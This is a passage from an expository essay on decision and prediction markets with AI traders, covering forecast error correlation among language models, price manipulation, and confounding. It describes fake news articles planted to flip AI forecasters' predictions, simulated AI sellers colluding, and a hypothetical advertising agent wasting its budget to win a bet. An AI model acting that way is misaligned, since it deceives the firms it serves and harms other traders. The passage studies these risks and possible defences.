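| Total trading | $135,000 | $120,000 | $144,000 | $157,000 |
| Final gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 1.1 cents | 2.3 cents |

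Interest raised the share of wealth in the two-year markets from 17% to 62%. It had much less effect on accuracy, because the longer wait had added only 0.7 percentage points to the error. Interest removed about 83% of that. In theory, the wait should have distorted prices by about six points. For example, if "yes" contracts on a 5% event sell for 11 cents, "no" contracts cost 89 cents and are worth 95 on average. Buying "no" would gain a trader less than 7% over two years, so it would be better to earn the safe 8% than to correct the price.

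Real markets have shown errors closer to those the theory predicts. Maresca cites a study of Intrade, an older betting site, which found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points in markets with more than 100 days to run. But less is known about distant events, so the delay before traders are paid may not have caused all of that error. The simulation avoids this problem by giving traders the same evidence in the short and long markets.

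That design also limits what the simulation can show. The traders received their evidence free, so none had to decide whether research was worth paying for. All ten were already in the market, whereas a real operator could use its AI elsewhere. Maresca had dropped the cautious traders after early trials because they hardly took part. The result is good evidence that paying interest leads AI traders to commit more money to a market they have already joined, but much weaker evidence that it would attract informed traders to a firm's market.

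Paying interest would be cheap for the firm with the oven. At 4% a year, the $89 stake in the earlier example would earn $3.55, which the firm could cover by keeping the stakes in a savings account. If the directors decide against launching, they refund the stakes at once and no further interest is due.

### When more trading adds no information

Maresca's traders had more information than their prices reflected. A single trader who reported the share of successes in its 200 trials would have been wrong by about 1.2 percentage points on average. After ten such traders had traded for ten rounds, the final price was wrong by 2.0 points even in the four-day markets. It was 1.6 points away from the average of the traders' own estimates, so averaging those estimates would probably have worked better than letting them trade. In all four versions, prices became less accurate as trading went on.

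A calm market can be just as uninformative. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) adapted a laboratory experiment in which human traders usually produce a bubble. An asset pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 unit each period, cash earns 5% interest, and the organisers buy the asset back for 14 units after 30 periods. Anyone can calculate from these figures that the asset is worth 14 units throughout. The average price in 19 human markets was typically about 21 units away from that value. In markets of 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the price was typically within one unit of it.

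Grok-2, however, produced a bubble and a crash, and one of the three markets that mixed six models also had a bubble. Overall, AI traders still priced the asset sensibly, and their strategies varied less than people's did. This could be an advantage in markets like MetaDAO's, where a trader's profit depends on the resale price and excitement can be self-reinforcing.

But the instructions in this experiment gave the traders everything they needed to work out the value, so it didn't test whether they could discover something like the oven's chance of success, which is not in any instructions. Henning and colleagues warn against using markets of AI traders to predict how human markets will behave, but they used models from 2024 or earlier, and Maresca cites later experiments in which language models made more human-like mistakes.

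*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) used a task closer to what a decision market has to do. Three AI traders received different clues that together settled a yes-or-no question, and they traded with an automated market maker. To combine the clues, each trader had to work out what the others knew from how they moved the price. In the two easier kinds of puzzle, the median final price of the correct answer was close to $1. It was only 73 cents in a harder kind and 50 cents, no better than a coin flip, in the hardest.

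Thin trading cannot explain these failures, since the market maker accepted every trade. Markets with six or nine rounds of trading were also no more accurate than markets with three. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the three easier kinds of puzzle when Galanis repeated the experiment with them in April 2026. On the hardest kind, they made fewer confident mistakes but left the price near 50 cents instead. That puzzle requires traders to reason about what other traders have inferred from others, which people also find difficult.

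Traders' knowledge seems to matter more than how much they trade. Galanis cites a study by Bossaerts and colleagues of real markets that used the LMSR. Informed traders were a small minority, but the markets that had them forecast better. He also cites Page and Siemroth, who looked at 664 experimental markets and found that prices reflected nearly all the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately. AI traders could therefore bring public information into the oven market's price, but the engineers would still have to supply the news of the faulty hinge.

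A sponsor can use its own accounts to check whether it is getting information or just activity. Under the LMSR, its loss on each question is

b × ln(final price/opening price),

using the prices of the outcome that happened. The loss is positive when trading moved the price towards the truth and negative when trading moved it away. If the firm's market maker breaks even over a hundred questions with the same b, the final prices were on average no better, by this logarithmic measure, than the ones the firm set at the start, however many trades the AI traders made.

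## Do many AI forecasters make a crowd?

Ten AI traders forecast better together than one alone only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two AI forecasters give the oven a 50% and a 90% chance of hitting its profit target, and it does. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. The average of their forecasts is 70%, which scores 0.09. The 0.04 improvement comes entirely from their disagreement, since it equals the average squared distance of the two forecasts from 70%.

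For any set of forecasts, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus a measure of how much they disagree. If two forecasters both say 70%, averaging gains nothing. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, which dates from the 1990s.

### What ten forecasters are worth

Error correlation, written ρ, is 0 when forecasters' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always make the same ones. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of an average of N forecasts has variance

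σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

With independent forecasters, it would be σ²/N. So N forecasters with correlated errors are worth only

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten forecasters with ρ = 0.70, that is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ but never passes it.

| Error correlation | 10 forecasters are worth | 100 are worth | No number is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
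| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The formula covers only errors that average out to zero over many questions. If every forecaster overestimates by ten percentage points, their average will also be ten points too high, however many forecasters there are.

### A market of copies

Begin and colleagues tested how shared errors affect a market. Their traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and they bet on factual questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one. Ten copies took turns trading for three rounds, starting with $100 each and keeping their winnings over 50 questions. A copy bet only when its stated confidence was higher than the price, and bet more when the gap was wider. With 95% confidence and a price of 60 cents, it spent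 35% of its money.

The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy answering alone. That gap is too small to show that trading did harm, because the market's score has a margin of error of 5.2 points and other runs with ten copies scored 68.0% and 70.4%. But ten traders were clearly not much better than one. Markets with five, 20 and 40 copies did no better, scoring between 66.0% and 69.6%.

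Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the kinds of answer that people or other models rate highly. They compared versions of three models from before and after this step:

| Model | ρ before | ρ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, small | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, large | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
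| Princeton's version of Llama 3 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

Their explanation is that preference training pushes every copy towards the same favoured answer. The effect is probably smaller than the Princeton result suggests, because that model was close to guessing before the training, and random guesses don't correlate. The large Tulu model also became ten points more accurate after the training. A firm would probably still choose the trained version, since even ten untrained copies were equivalent to only about two independent forecasters.

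Begin and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between different models than between copies of the same model. Across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM, the correlation was 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between copies. At a correlation of 0.40, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The models answered separately, so the study does not show how accurate a market of different models would be.

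### Traders who bet against the truth

In other runs, Begin and colleagues told some of the copies to work out the right answer and bet against it. They compared the market with a debate, in which the copies read one another's answers before answering again.

| Honest copies | Adversaries | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
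| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate worked better when most copies were honest, but it collapsed when most were not. A dishonest copy can repeat a misleading argument for free, but it pays more for each further purchase from an automated market maker.

The researchers then programmed the adversaries to skip a trade whenever the right answer's price was above 65 cents. Accuracy rose to 77.2% with eight adversaries and 75.2% with nine. The researchers imposed this rule, which relied on knowing the right answer, although the paper describes the adversaries as deterring themselves. The rule stopped them mainly when the price was already correct, which may be why these markets did better than markets with no adversaries. The copies also claimed 90–100% confidence whether or not they were right, so they bet heavily and made an established price expensive to overturn. Begin and colleagues therefore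 treat the improvement as an upper limit.

All of these experiments used small models to answer factual questions. Models trained on similar text have probably picked up the same misconceptions, so TruthfulQA may make their errors look more alike than they would on questions about the future.

### Shared errors in real forecasts

Larger models also share errors when they forecast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Leaving out questions whose answers the models probably remembered made almost no difference. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

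Some of the correlation between the models' errors comes from surprising outcomes rather than mistakes. When an event with a 20% chance happens, every sensible forecaster is off by about 80 points in the same direction. Two perfect forecasters would have an error correlation of 1. A high correlation therefore means that a second forecaster adds little, not necessarily that the first made mistakes. People answering Spiro's questions would have faced the same surprises, so the human range from other research may not be a fair comparison.

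However, all three models did share a real bias toward "yes", overestimating its chance by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They were also much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, whose Brier score was 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model. Spiro asked them for only a number, without search or written reasoning, so they had far less to work with than the AI forecasters that now compete with Pros.

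Spiro also looked for signs that AI errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd later moved towards the models' answers. But it was also moving towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, any remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones made after 1 February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's launch, so it is weak evidence about 2026, when top forecasters use AI in their research.

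The influence may run mostly from humans to models. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT launched, the crowd and the models tended to overestimate the same topics, and both overestimated technology questions by about 25 points. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, adding human traders would not reliably correct an AI's mistakes. But the comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared on questions that resolved after the launch, possibly by chance.

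In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) had a larger group of fifteen models give probabilities, again without searching, on questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. On 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, the plain average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than answering 50% every time.

Douven then trained two programs on older questions to combine the 15 forecasts. The programs scored 0.241 and 0.264. The better one tended to rely on models whose errors differed from the others', largely regardless of how accurate they were. It gave nine models negative weights, so a high probability from any of them lowered the final forecast.

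Much of this improvement may have come from keeping probabilities closer to 50%. One program barely beat the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, and the other did not. Douven also found a formula that scored 0.243 using only two of the models, and its probabilities always stay between 27% and 73%. Still, the programs did pick up some useful information from the differences between models. They gave a statement that turned out true a higher probability than one that turned out false 63–66% of the time, while the plain average did so only half the time.

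The human market did much better on a set of 208 questions. Manifold's prices from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, scored 0.132, while the average of the models scored 0.266 (lower is better). Only the traders could look things up, so this doesn't show that people would beat a group of AI forecasters with search tools.

### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

Wilson reports that in summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots in Metaculus's tournament scored −12.08 against the Pros, while the best ten scored −0.26. On a yes-or-no question, −12.08 is like giving the actual outcome a 50% chance when the Pros gave it 56%.

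Correlation alone cannot explain such a drop, because a new member that makes the same mistakes as the rest of the team does not change the team's forecast. The new members must be less accurate to make the forecast worse. Metaculus reached the same conclusion in spring, when the top bot scored −4.51 by itself and teams of two to ten scored about −2. Larger teams did worse until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. Teams of ten did not clearly beat teams of two, as one would expect if good bots share most of their errors, though the results for small teams are noisy.

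But if the weak bots' errors were independent, most would cancel out in a median of 274 forecasts, and the bots could hardly do so much damage. They probably miss in the same direction. Many of them are built alike. In spring, Metaculus itself entered 65 bots that used the same instructions with different models or search tools.

A market can handle weak forecasters better than a simple median can, since traders who keep losing have less money to bet with. But this doesn't correct errors that all the traders share. In the experiments by Begin and colleagues, winners kept their money from one question to the next, but every trader was a copy of the same model, so there was no better-informed trader to win it.

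### When agreement means little

Suppose the kitchen firm's directors trust the no-launch price of 55 cents but are unsure about the launch price of 62 cents, because a single AI forecast of the launch is typically off by ten percentage points. If ten independent AI traders set the launch price, the price would typically be off by about three points, and a gap of seven would be fairly convincing. If the traders' errors instead have a correlation of 0.70, the price would typically be off by about 8.5 points, and the gap could easily be due to error.

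The market looks the same in both cases. Ten accounts have traded and the price has settled. But all ten may run on one model that relied on the same optimistic article about countertop ovens. The directors would then be acting on one opinion while believing they had ten. Some shared errors do no harm because they affect both prices equally. Forecasts that are too optimistic about kitchen appliances in general will raise both prices and leave the gap between them unchanged, but excess optimism about ovens will raise only the launch price.

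An extreme example comes from stock tips. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large companies, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. When all three gave an opinion on the same stock, they all said "buy" about 96% of the time, so an investor would have learned little from seeing them agree. Their error correlation was 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, and Zhang calculates that three independent advisers of the same quality would have reached 64.9%. These results come from one person's record of one market.

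Letting AI forecasters talk to each other can create agreement without improving the answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small models to make rough estimates of quantities that nobody could look up. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement within a team but barely changed the error its members shared on each question. The estimates were about as wrong after the debate but looked far more certain, because they no longer had the wide spread that might have warned a reader to be careful.

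Begin and colleagues recommend that betting platforms track N_eff and consider disclosing which models their traders use. A firm that runs its own market can require each AI trader's operator to name the model.

### Getting forecasters to differ

Running the same forecaster several times is the cheapest remedy, and it can help a little. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with a search tool improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. Begin and colleagues found no gain from their copies. Search may explain the difference, because separate runs can find different evidence. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments without search, teams of 30 copies had errors only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the copies' errors had been free to cancel.

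Developers can also make copies of a model behave differently. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies separate roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference that could be luck. Random mistakes also lower the correlation, without making the forecasters more useful. When the team varied how randomly each copy chose its words, the correlation fell by nearly as much, but accuracy dropped to 66.0%.

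Mixing models from different companies works better, provided the models are good and different. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They gave five models research gathered in advance and tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among them with no more than three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

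Grok 4 was only third-best by itself, but leaving it out lowered the team's score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team and scored it on the same questions, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones. One bot maker in Metaculus's spring tournament also included Grok for its low correlation with other models. That bot came 11th, the highest place for any bot with public code.

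Other mixtures have gained less. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which covered 104 football matches, averaging the forecasts of several companies' models improved on the typical member's Brier score by only 0.0047, or about 1%, because the models hardly disagreed. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. A firm with one forecaster that is clearly better than the rest may therefore gain nothing by adding others.

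Giving forecasters different evidence is more promising for a firm. A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that AI forecasters with separate evidence avoid copying each other and revise their views more substantially than those that share evidence. It also reports that discussion improves accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. The kitchen firm could give one AI trader the laboratory's test reports, another the retailers' orders and a third the accounts. The first trader would then have evidence of the faulty hinge, and its bets would lower the launch price even if all three traders ran on the same model.

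## Do AI traders make manipulation harder or easier?

If the engineers' test reports lower the launch price, a project manager whose job depends on the oven may want to push it back up. AI traders make it harder for the manager to do this by betting, because they can spot a price that is too high with little effort. But they also give the manager a way to raise the price without betting, by planting false evidence where the AI traders will search.

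### Why a manipulator might help

Suppose the right launch price is 50 cents, and the manager pays $28.09 for 50 contracts to raise it to 62 cents. If the firm launches, the manager will lose $3.09 on average. A trader who knows the right price can expect to gain the same $3.09 by pushing it back to 50 cents, so the manager's loss pays for the correction.

Hanson argues in *Rah Price Manipulators* that someone who bets only to move a price is like any other careless bettor, and careless bettors attract informed ones. When traders know that somebody might be manipulating a market, they do more research and bet more, so its prices should be more accurate on average. He accepts that a purchase raises the price if everyone else does nothing.

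*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models the argument mathematically. A manipulator wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders don't know. The average target has no effect on the price, because traders allow for it. If they expect managers to push launch prices up by five cents, they treat a price of 60 cents as 55. A less predictable target can make prices more accurate, because it increases the profit from being well informed.

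The traders in this model don't mind risk, never run out of money and pay nothing to trade. They also know how strongly the manipulator wants to move the price. Few real markets meet these conditions, and Hanson says the theory is no guarantee.

The cost of research matters too. A trader wouldn't pay $8 for a forecast to win the manager's $3.09, but would pay 10 cents. To that extent, cheap AI forecasts strengthen Hanson's argument.

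### What happened in experiments

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory in 2006. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes the design. People traded an asset worth one of three amounts. Half of them were told one of the two wrong amounts and the rest were told the other, so together they had enough information to identify the right one. In some markets, certain traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders allowed for this, and the manipulation didn't work.

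These manipulators had an obvious aim and lost their own money when they overpaid. Deck and colleagues tested a much stronger manipulator. Eight traders each received 300 units of money and a clue about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100, which was right two times in three. The manipulator knew the asset's value, had 1,200 units, and earned money only by misleading people watching the prices.

The average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the best possible estimate in one set of 20 markets without manipulators, and 0.59 in another. In a third set, where a manipulator was active in 16 of the 20 markets, the correlation was 0.02. Deck and colleagues ran each version only once and deliberately favoured the manipulator, but a manager whose job is at stake might also treat trading losses as minor.

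Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) tested something closer to a decision market in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*. In each of their 14 sessions, eight people traded in 14 markets while four managers watched the prices and voted on what to do. In some markets, two of the traders stood to gain if the managers chose a policy that hurt everyone else. Prices pointed to the right policy in more than 90% of markets without these manipulators. That fell to 75% when everyone knew manipulators were present, and to 68% when people knew only that they might be.

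Suspicion of manipulation did harm even in markets without manipulators, where managers who thought there was a 50% chance of manipulation missed out on 37% of what the best policy could have earned them. When manipulators were present, the managers would have done better to ignore the market, although always following the highest price would still have been worthwhile.

The largest field test used far smaller sums. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, studied 817 markets on Manifold, averaging 27 traders each. They randomly assigned each market to have its price raised by five percentage points, lowered by five, or left alone. No bet cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money, which users could turn into a $2 donation to charity.

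These bets opened a ten-point gap between the raised and lowered prices. About 7.5 points remained after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. An opponent of the oven could use the same tactic, lowering the launch price by five points and raising the no-launch price by five. The oven's seven-point advantage would become a three-point disadvantage. If prices recovered as slowly as they did on Manifold, the oven would still be half a point behind a week later.

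Prices recovered faster where more people traded. In markets with at least the median number of traders, 33% of the change disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in markets with fewer. The figure was 47% for questions that also appeared on Metaculus and 23% for the rest, though that difference could be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi explain that traders without another source of estimates treat the price as evidence. In their model, the price never recovers if traders trust it completely.

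They repeated the test in 110 markets that paid out in a currency people could exchange for dollars. Moving a price by four points cost $15.72 on average, and some of the effect remained six days later. They suspect that a determined manipulator who kept betting in varied amounts would do better than they did.

Bots were already doing a large share of the trading on Manifold, and they did not prevent any of this. But the experiment took place before AI forecasters caught up with the best human forecasters, and many of those bots may have done no research.

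Manipulators have usually had less success in election markets, where their bets moved prices only briefly, according to a summary in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). One exception was Intrade's market on the 2012 presidential election, where Rothschild and Sethi (2015) found that a well-funded trader had manipulated the price for a sustained period with modest success. The market's forecasts were still accurate overall. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets that strictly limited how much one person could bet. A firm's market on an oven would have few traders and no outside estimates, so it would resemble the Manifold markets that recovered slowly.

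### When the decision is worth more than the bet

Someone who manipulates a decision market can get the decision they want, while manipulating an ordinary prediction market may gain them little besides a misleading headline. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* shows how much this matters with a hypothetical DAO that approves a proposal if the DAO's token trades at least 2% higher in the pass market than in the fail market.

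A proposer asks this DAO to pay his consulting company $1 million for work it doesn't need. Traders think the token will be worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.98 if it passes. To win approval, he must keep the pass price at $1.02 by buying from everyone who wants to sell. He overpays by $0.04 per token, so others would have to sell him 25 million tokens to cancel out his gain. If they sell him 10 million, he overpays by $400,000 in total and comes out $600,000 ahead. If the proposal fails, the software cancels the trades and he loses only the cost of submitting it.

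Holders may be slow to sell because selling means giving up their tokens if the proposal passes. Someone who expects the token to do well in the long run might want far more than $1.02 for it, even if they think the payment is a waste. MetaDAO's traders stopped Ben Hawkins, but he was bidding about twice the market price. A proposer who offers only 2% more than the fail price gives holders much less reason to sell.

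A reader of the post replied that holders would sell more readily than this, because they would expect one successful raid to be followed by others. He cited a developer who had asked Kleros, another blockchain organisation, for a job at an inflated salary. The direct cost might have been 1–2% of the token's value, but the reader would have valued the token 5–10% lower if the proposal had passed. With the same discount, the token in the $1 million example would be worth $0.90–0.95 after approval. A proposer who bought 10 million tokens at $1.02 would then lose between $700,000 and $1.2 million on them, and the scheme would become unprofitable once the discount passed 8%.

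The post's author answered that the DAO judges each proposal separately by the same rule, so one bad approval need not lead to another and may only reveal an existing weakness. Holders may also prefer to keep the token even if they expect it to fall. The effect the reader described probably makes some raids unprofitable, but a DAO cannot rely on it because it depends on how pessimistic the holders are and how many sell.

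In a second scheme, the DAO does want the work, but the proposer does it only if enough traders sell. He asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that would cost him $180,000 to deliver, under terms that don't oblige him to deliver it. If few traders bet against delivery by selling, he might be able to hold the price up for $120,000 and skip the work. If traders sell so much that holding the price up would cost $300,000, he does the work instead, and the tokens he bought turn out to be worth what he paid.

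### What AI traders can correct

AI traders can do the research cheaply. A trader who sells a million tokens at $1.02 when they are worth $0.98 gains $40,000 if the proposal passes, so an $8 forecast is a trivial expense.

AI traders corrected prices in a simulation that mixed them with traders who bought and sold at random (*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, 2026). The price stayed closer to the asset's true value as AI replaced more of the random traders, and this held for all three models tested. Agreement between the AI traders helped when their shared information was accurate.

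Correcting the price in the $1 million example takes far more money than finding the error. An AI trader that bets against 25 million tokens at $1.02 gains $1 million if they are worth $0.98, but loses $2 million if the project is better than it looked and they are worth $1.10. If those are the only two possibilities, it should bet only if it puts the probability of $0.98 above two-thirds, and its operator must be able to afford the loss. Running more copies of the same model doesn't spread the risk, because the copies will usually make the same mistakes.

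Traders also earn nothing from a successful defence, as in the Hawkins case, so a DAO that wants AI traders to guard it may have to pay them.

A firm could instead publish an independent AI forecast beside the price, which might help traders as Metaculus's estimates seemed to on Manifold. The AI would have to forecast without seeing the price. Many current systems adjust their forecasts towards the market's, so a manipulated price would also distort the forecast meant to expose it.

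AI traders also make other routes to a wrong price more important. None of them requires a manipulator to keep overpaying for contracts:

| Route to a wrong price | Evidence from real markets | Evidence with AI traders or forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Planting false evidence | Fake press releases have moved prices | Experiments on saved news archives |
| Making many bots react alike | Some bots already look for suspected insiders | Only argued |
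| Collusion between algorithms | Suspected by a US regulator | Simulations |
| Influencing the event itself | Found in very short bets on asset prices | Only argued |

### Planting false evidence

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested what happens when an AI forecaster finds a fake news report. They assumed the attacker knows the question but not which system will answer it or how that system searches. For each of 183 questions about shares and 308 from forecasting and betting sites, they added one fabricated article to a saved archive of genuine news. When current models from five companies read the article, they reversed 74–82% of the forecasts that had contradicted it. A genuine article in the same position had about a third of the effect.

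Thorough searching made the problem worse. A simple system that searched once found the fake article in 17–33% of runs, depending on the topic. Reconstructions of two leading systems, the AIA Forecaster and one by Elon Musk's company xAI, found it in about 90% of runs. When the reconstructions did their own searching, they reversed 22–26% of the sports forecasts that opposed the article and 63–74% of the political ones.

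The models could not reliably distinguish fake articles from genuine ones. When Zhang and Stadie asked them whether articles were fabricated, they flagged the fake ones but also nearly half of the genuine ones. The attack barely changed average accuracy, because the attacker's preferred answer sometimes turned out to be right. A firm that checked only its forecaster's Brier score could therefore miss the attack.

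*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) found similar effects with small models on 500 ForecastBench questions. Among forecasts that started on the opposite side of 50% from the one the fake articles supported, one article moved 56% across the line and ten moved 89%. Chance explains part of this, since about 12% crossed when the researchers reran the same forecaster. In one case, five fake articles raised the forecast chance of insolvency for Tether, a digital currency issuer, from 15% to 95%.

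The fake articles had the same effect whether they were attributed to a major news agency or an obscure website. The effect was largest when fake articles made up most of what the model read. This is a particular danger for the kitchen firm, because a search for its unreleased oven would find almost no genuine articles to outweigh a fake one.

Defences are only partly effective. Zhang and Stadie combined a filter for suspicious articles with a method that splits the archive into parts, makes a forecast from each and takes the median. The combination stopped attacks that used four fake articles but not sixteen, and it discarded 39% of the genuine news. The second method also requires control of the archive, which a system searching the open web doesn't have. A firm could restrict its AI traders to internal documents, but the project manager may have written some of them.

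Hanson's argument doesn't cover planted evidence, because the AI traders place the losing bets and their operators, not the manipulator, bear the loss. A market still has one advantage over a single AI forecast, because an employee who knows that a planted article is false can profit by betting against it. But she may be betting against ten AI traders that have all read the article, and she needs enough money to outweigh their bets.

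### Bots that copy and algorithms that collude

AI traders can also mislead one another. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that some AI bots look for bets that resemble insider trading and alert people to join in. If enough traders follow such signals, someone could imitate an insider and get the followers to push the price further at their own expense. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the argument that naive traders can produce efficient market results assumes their errors are independent.

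Trading algorithms can also keep a price wrong without anyone planning it. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated trading algorithms that were given an asset's value and learned by trial and error how heavily to bet on it. Although the algorithms could not communicate, they learned to limit their bets, which raised their profits and made the price less informative.

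This happened in two ways. In markets with little random trading and inefficient prices, the algorithms traded cautiously as long as the price stayed near the level they expected. If it moved far from that level, they all began trading aggressively, which cut everyone's profits. That threat kept each of them from trading aggressively first. In noisier markets, an algorithm would often abandon an aggressive strategy after an unlucky loss and never learn that the strategy was usually profitable. As a result, all the algorithms ended up trading too cautiously.

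Dou and colleagues gave every trader the same simple algorithm, which made collusion easier, though they say collusion can occur without it. Their traders were not language models. But *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes simulated auctions in which AI sellers were more likely to collude when they could message each other. Instructions about oversight also changed the sellers' behaviour.

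A firm's own market is probably less exposed to this danger. The colluding algorithms made their extra profit from people who kept trading at wrong prices, and few such people would trade in a market about an oven. If nobody else is trading, an automated market maker pays the same total for moving a price from 50 to 60 cents, no matter how slowly the traders move it.

### Traders who can change the outcome

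Some traders can cause the outcome they bet on. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* identifies this in very short-term bets on an asset's price. A trader who holds a contract buys or sells the asset just before the contract settles, which moves the price that determines the payout. This takes money from other traders and makes the asset's price less informative.

People inside an institution may also be able to influence the decisions that traders bet on, or at least know them early. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined bets of at least $2,500 on Polymarket outcomes priced at 35 cents or less. These bets won 14% of the time overall but 52% of the time in markets on military action, where a small group decides what happens. The pattern suggests insider trading without proving it, because the public may have misjudged these events. It also doesn't show whether any officials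 involved influenced the decisions or only knew about them.

A credible threat can be enough to make a decision market approve an excessive payment. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives another example, in which a company asks a DAO to renew a grant for $500,000, although its services are worth only $100,000. The company threatens to withdraw its services and do damage if the DAO refuses. The threat lowers the token's price in the fail market, where trades count only if the grant is refused, from $1.00 to $0.965. The pass price is $0.99, about 2.6% higher, so the DAO pays. Better forecasts don't help, because the prices are already right. The DAO might do better by always refusing such demands, but its market compares only paying this demand with refusing it.

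AI agents could bet on results that they can also affect. Suppose the kitchen firm lets an agent manage the oven's advertising and also trade on whether the firm will hit its profit target. The agent could bet that the firm will miss the target and then waste the advertising budget. No experiment described here has tested this. The firm could ban agents from trading on results they can affect, but that would exclude the agents that know most about the oven.

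## Can conditional forecasts show what a decision would cause?

The directors need to know what launching the oven would change. Even if nobody manipulates the market, prices of 62 cents for a launch and 55 cents for no launch don't prove that the oven would help, because futures in which the firm launches may differ in other ways from futures in which it doesn't.

Suppose the directors will launch only if a large retailer places an early order. The order has a 40% chance of arriving, and the retailer will place it only if shoppers are spending freely. With or without the oven, the firm has a 70% chance of hitting its profit target if shoppers are spending freely and a 45% chance if they aren't. Well-informed traders would pay 70 cents for the launch contract and 45 cents for the no-launch contract. The oven would seem to add 25 percentage points to the chance of hitting the target, though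 it has no effect. If the directors ignored the order, the chance would be 55% whether they launched the oven or dropped it.

Statisticians write P(target | launch) for the chance of meeting the target given that the firm launches, and P(target | do(launch)) for the chance if somebody makes it launch. Here they are 70% and 55%. A conditional contract pays out only if the firm launches, so its price estimates P(target | launch).

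*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection in 2015, using an imaginary presidential election to show how confounding could lead a society run by futarchy to choose wrongly.

### Dynomight's coins

The best-known version comes from the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. Each coin has a market in contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. A day before trading ends, the organiser reveals which side coin B always lands on. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

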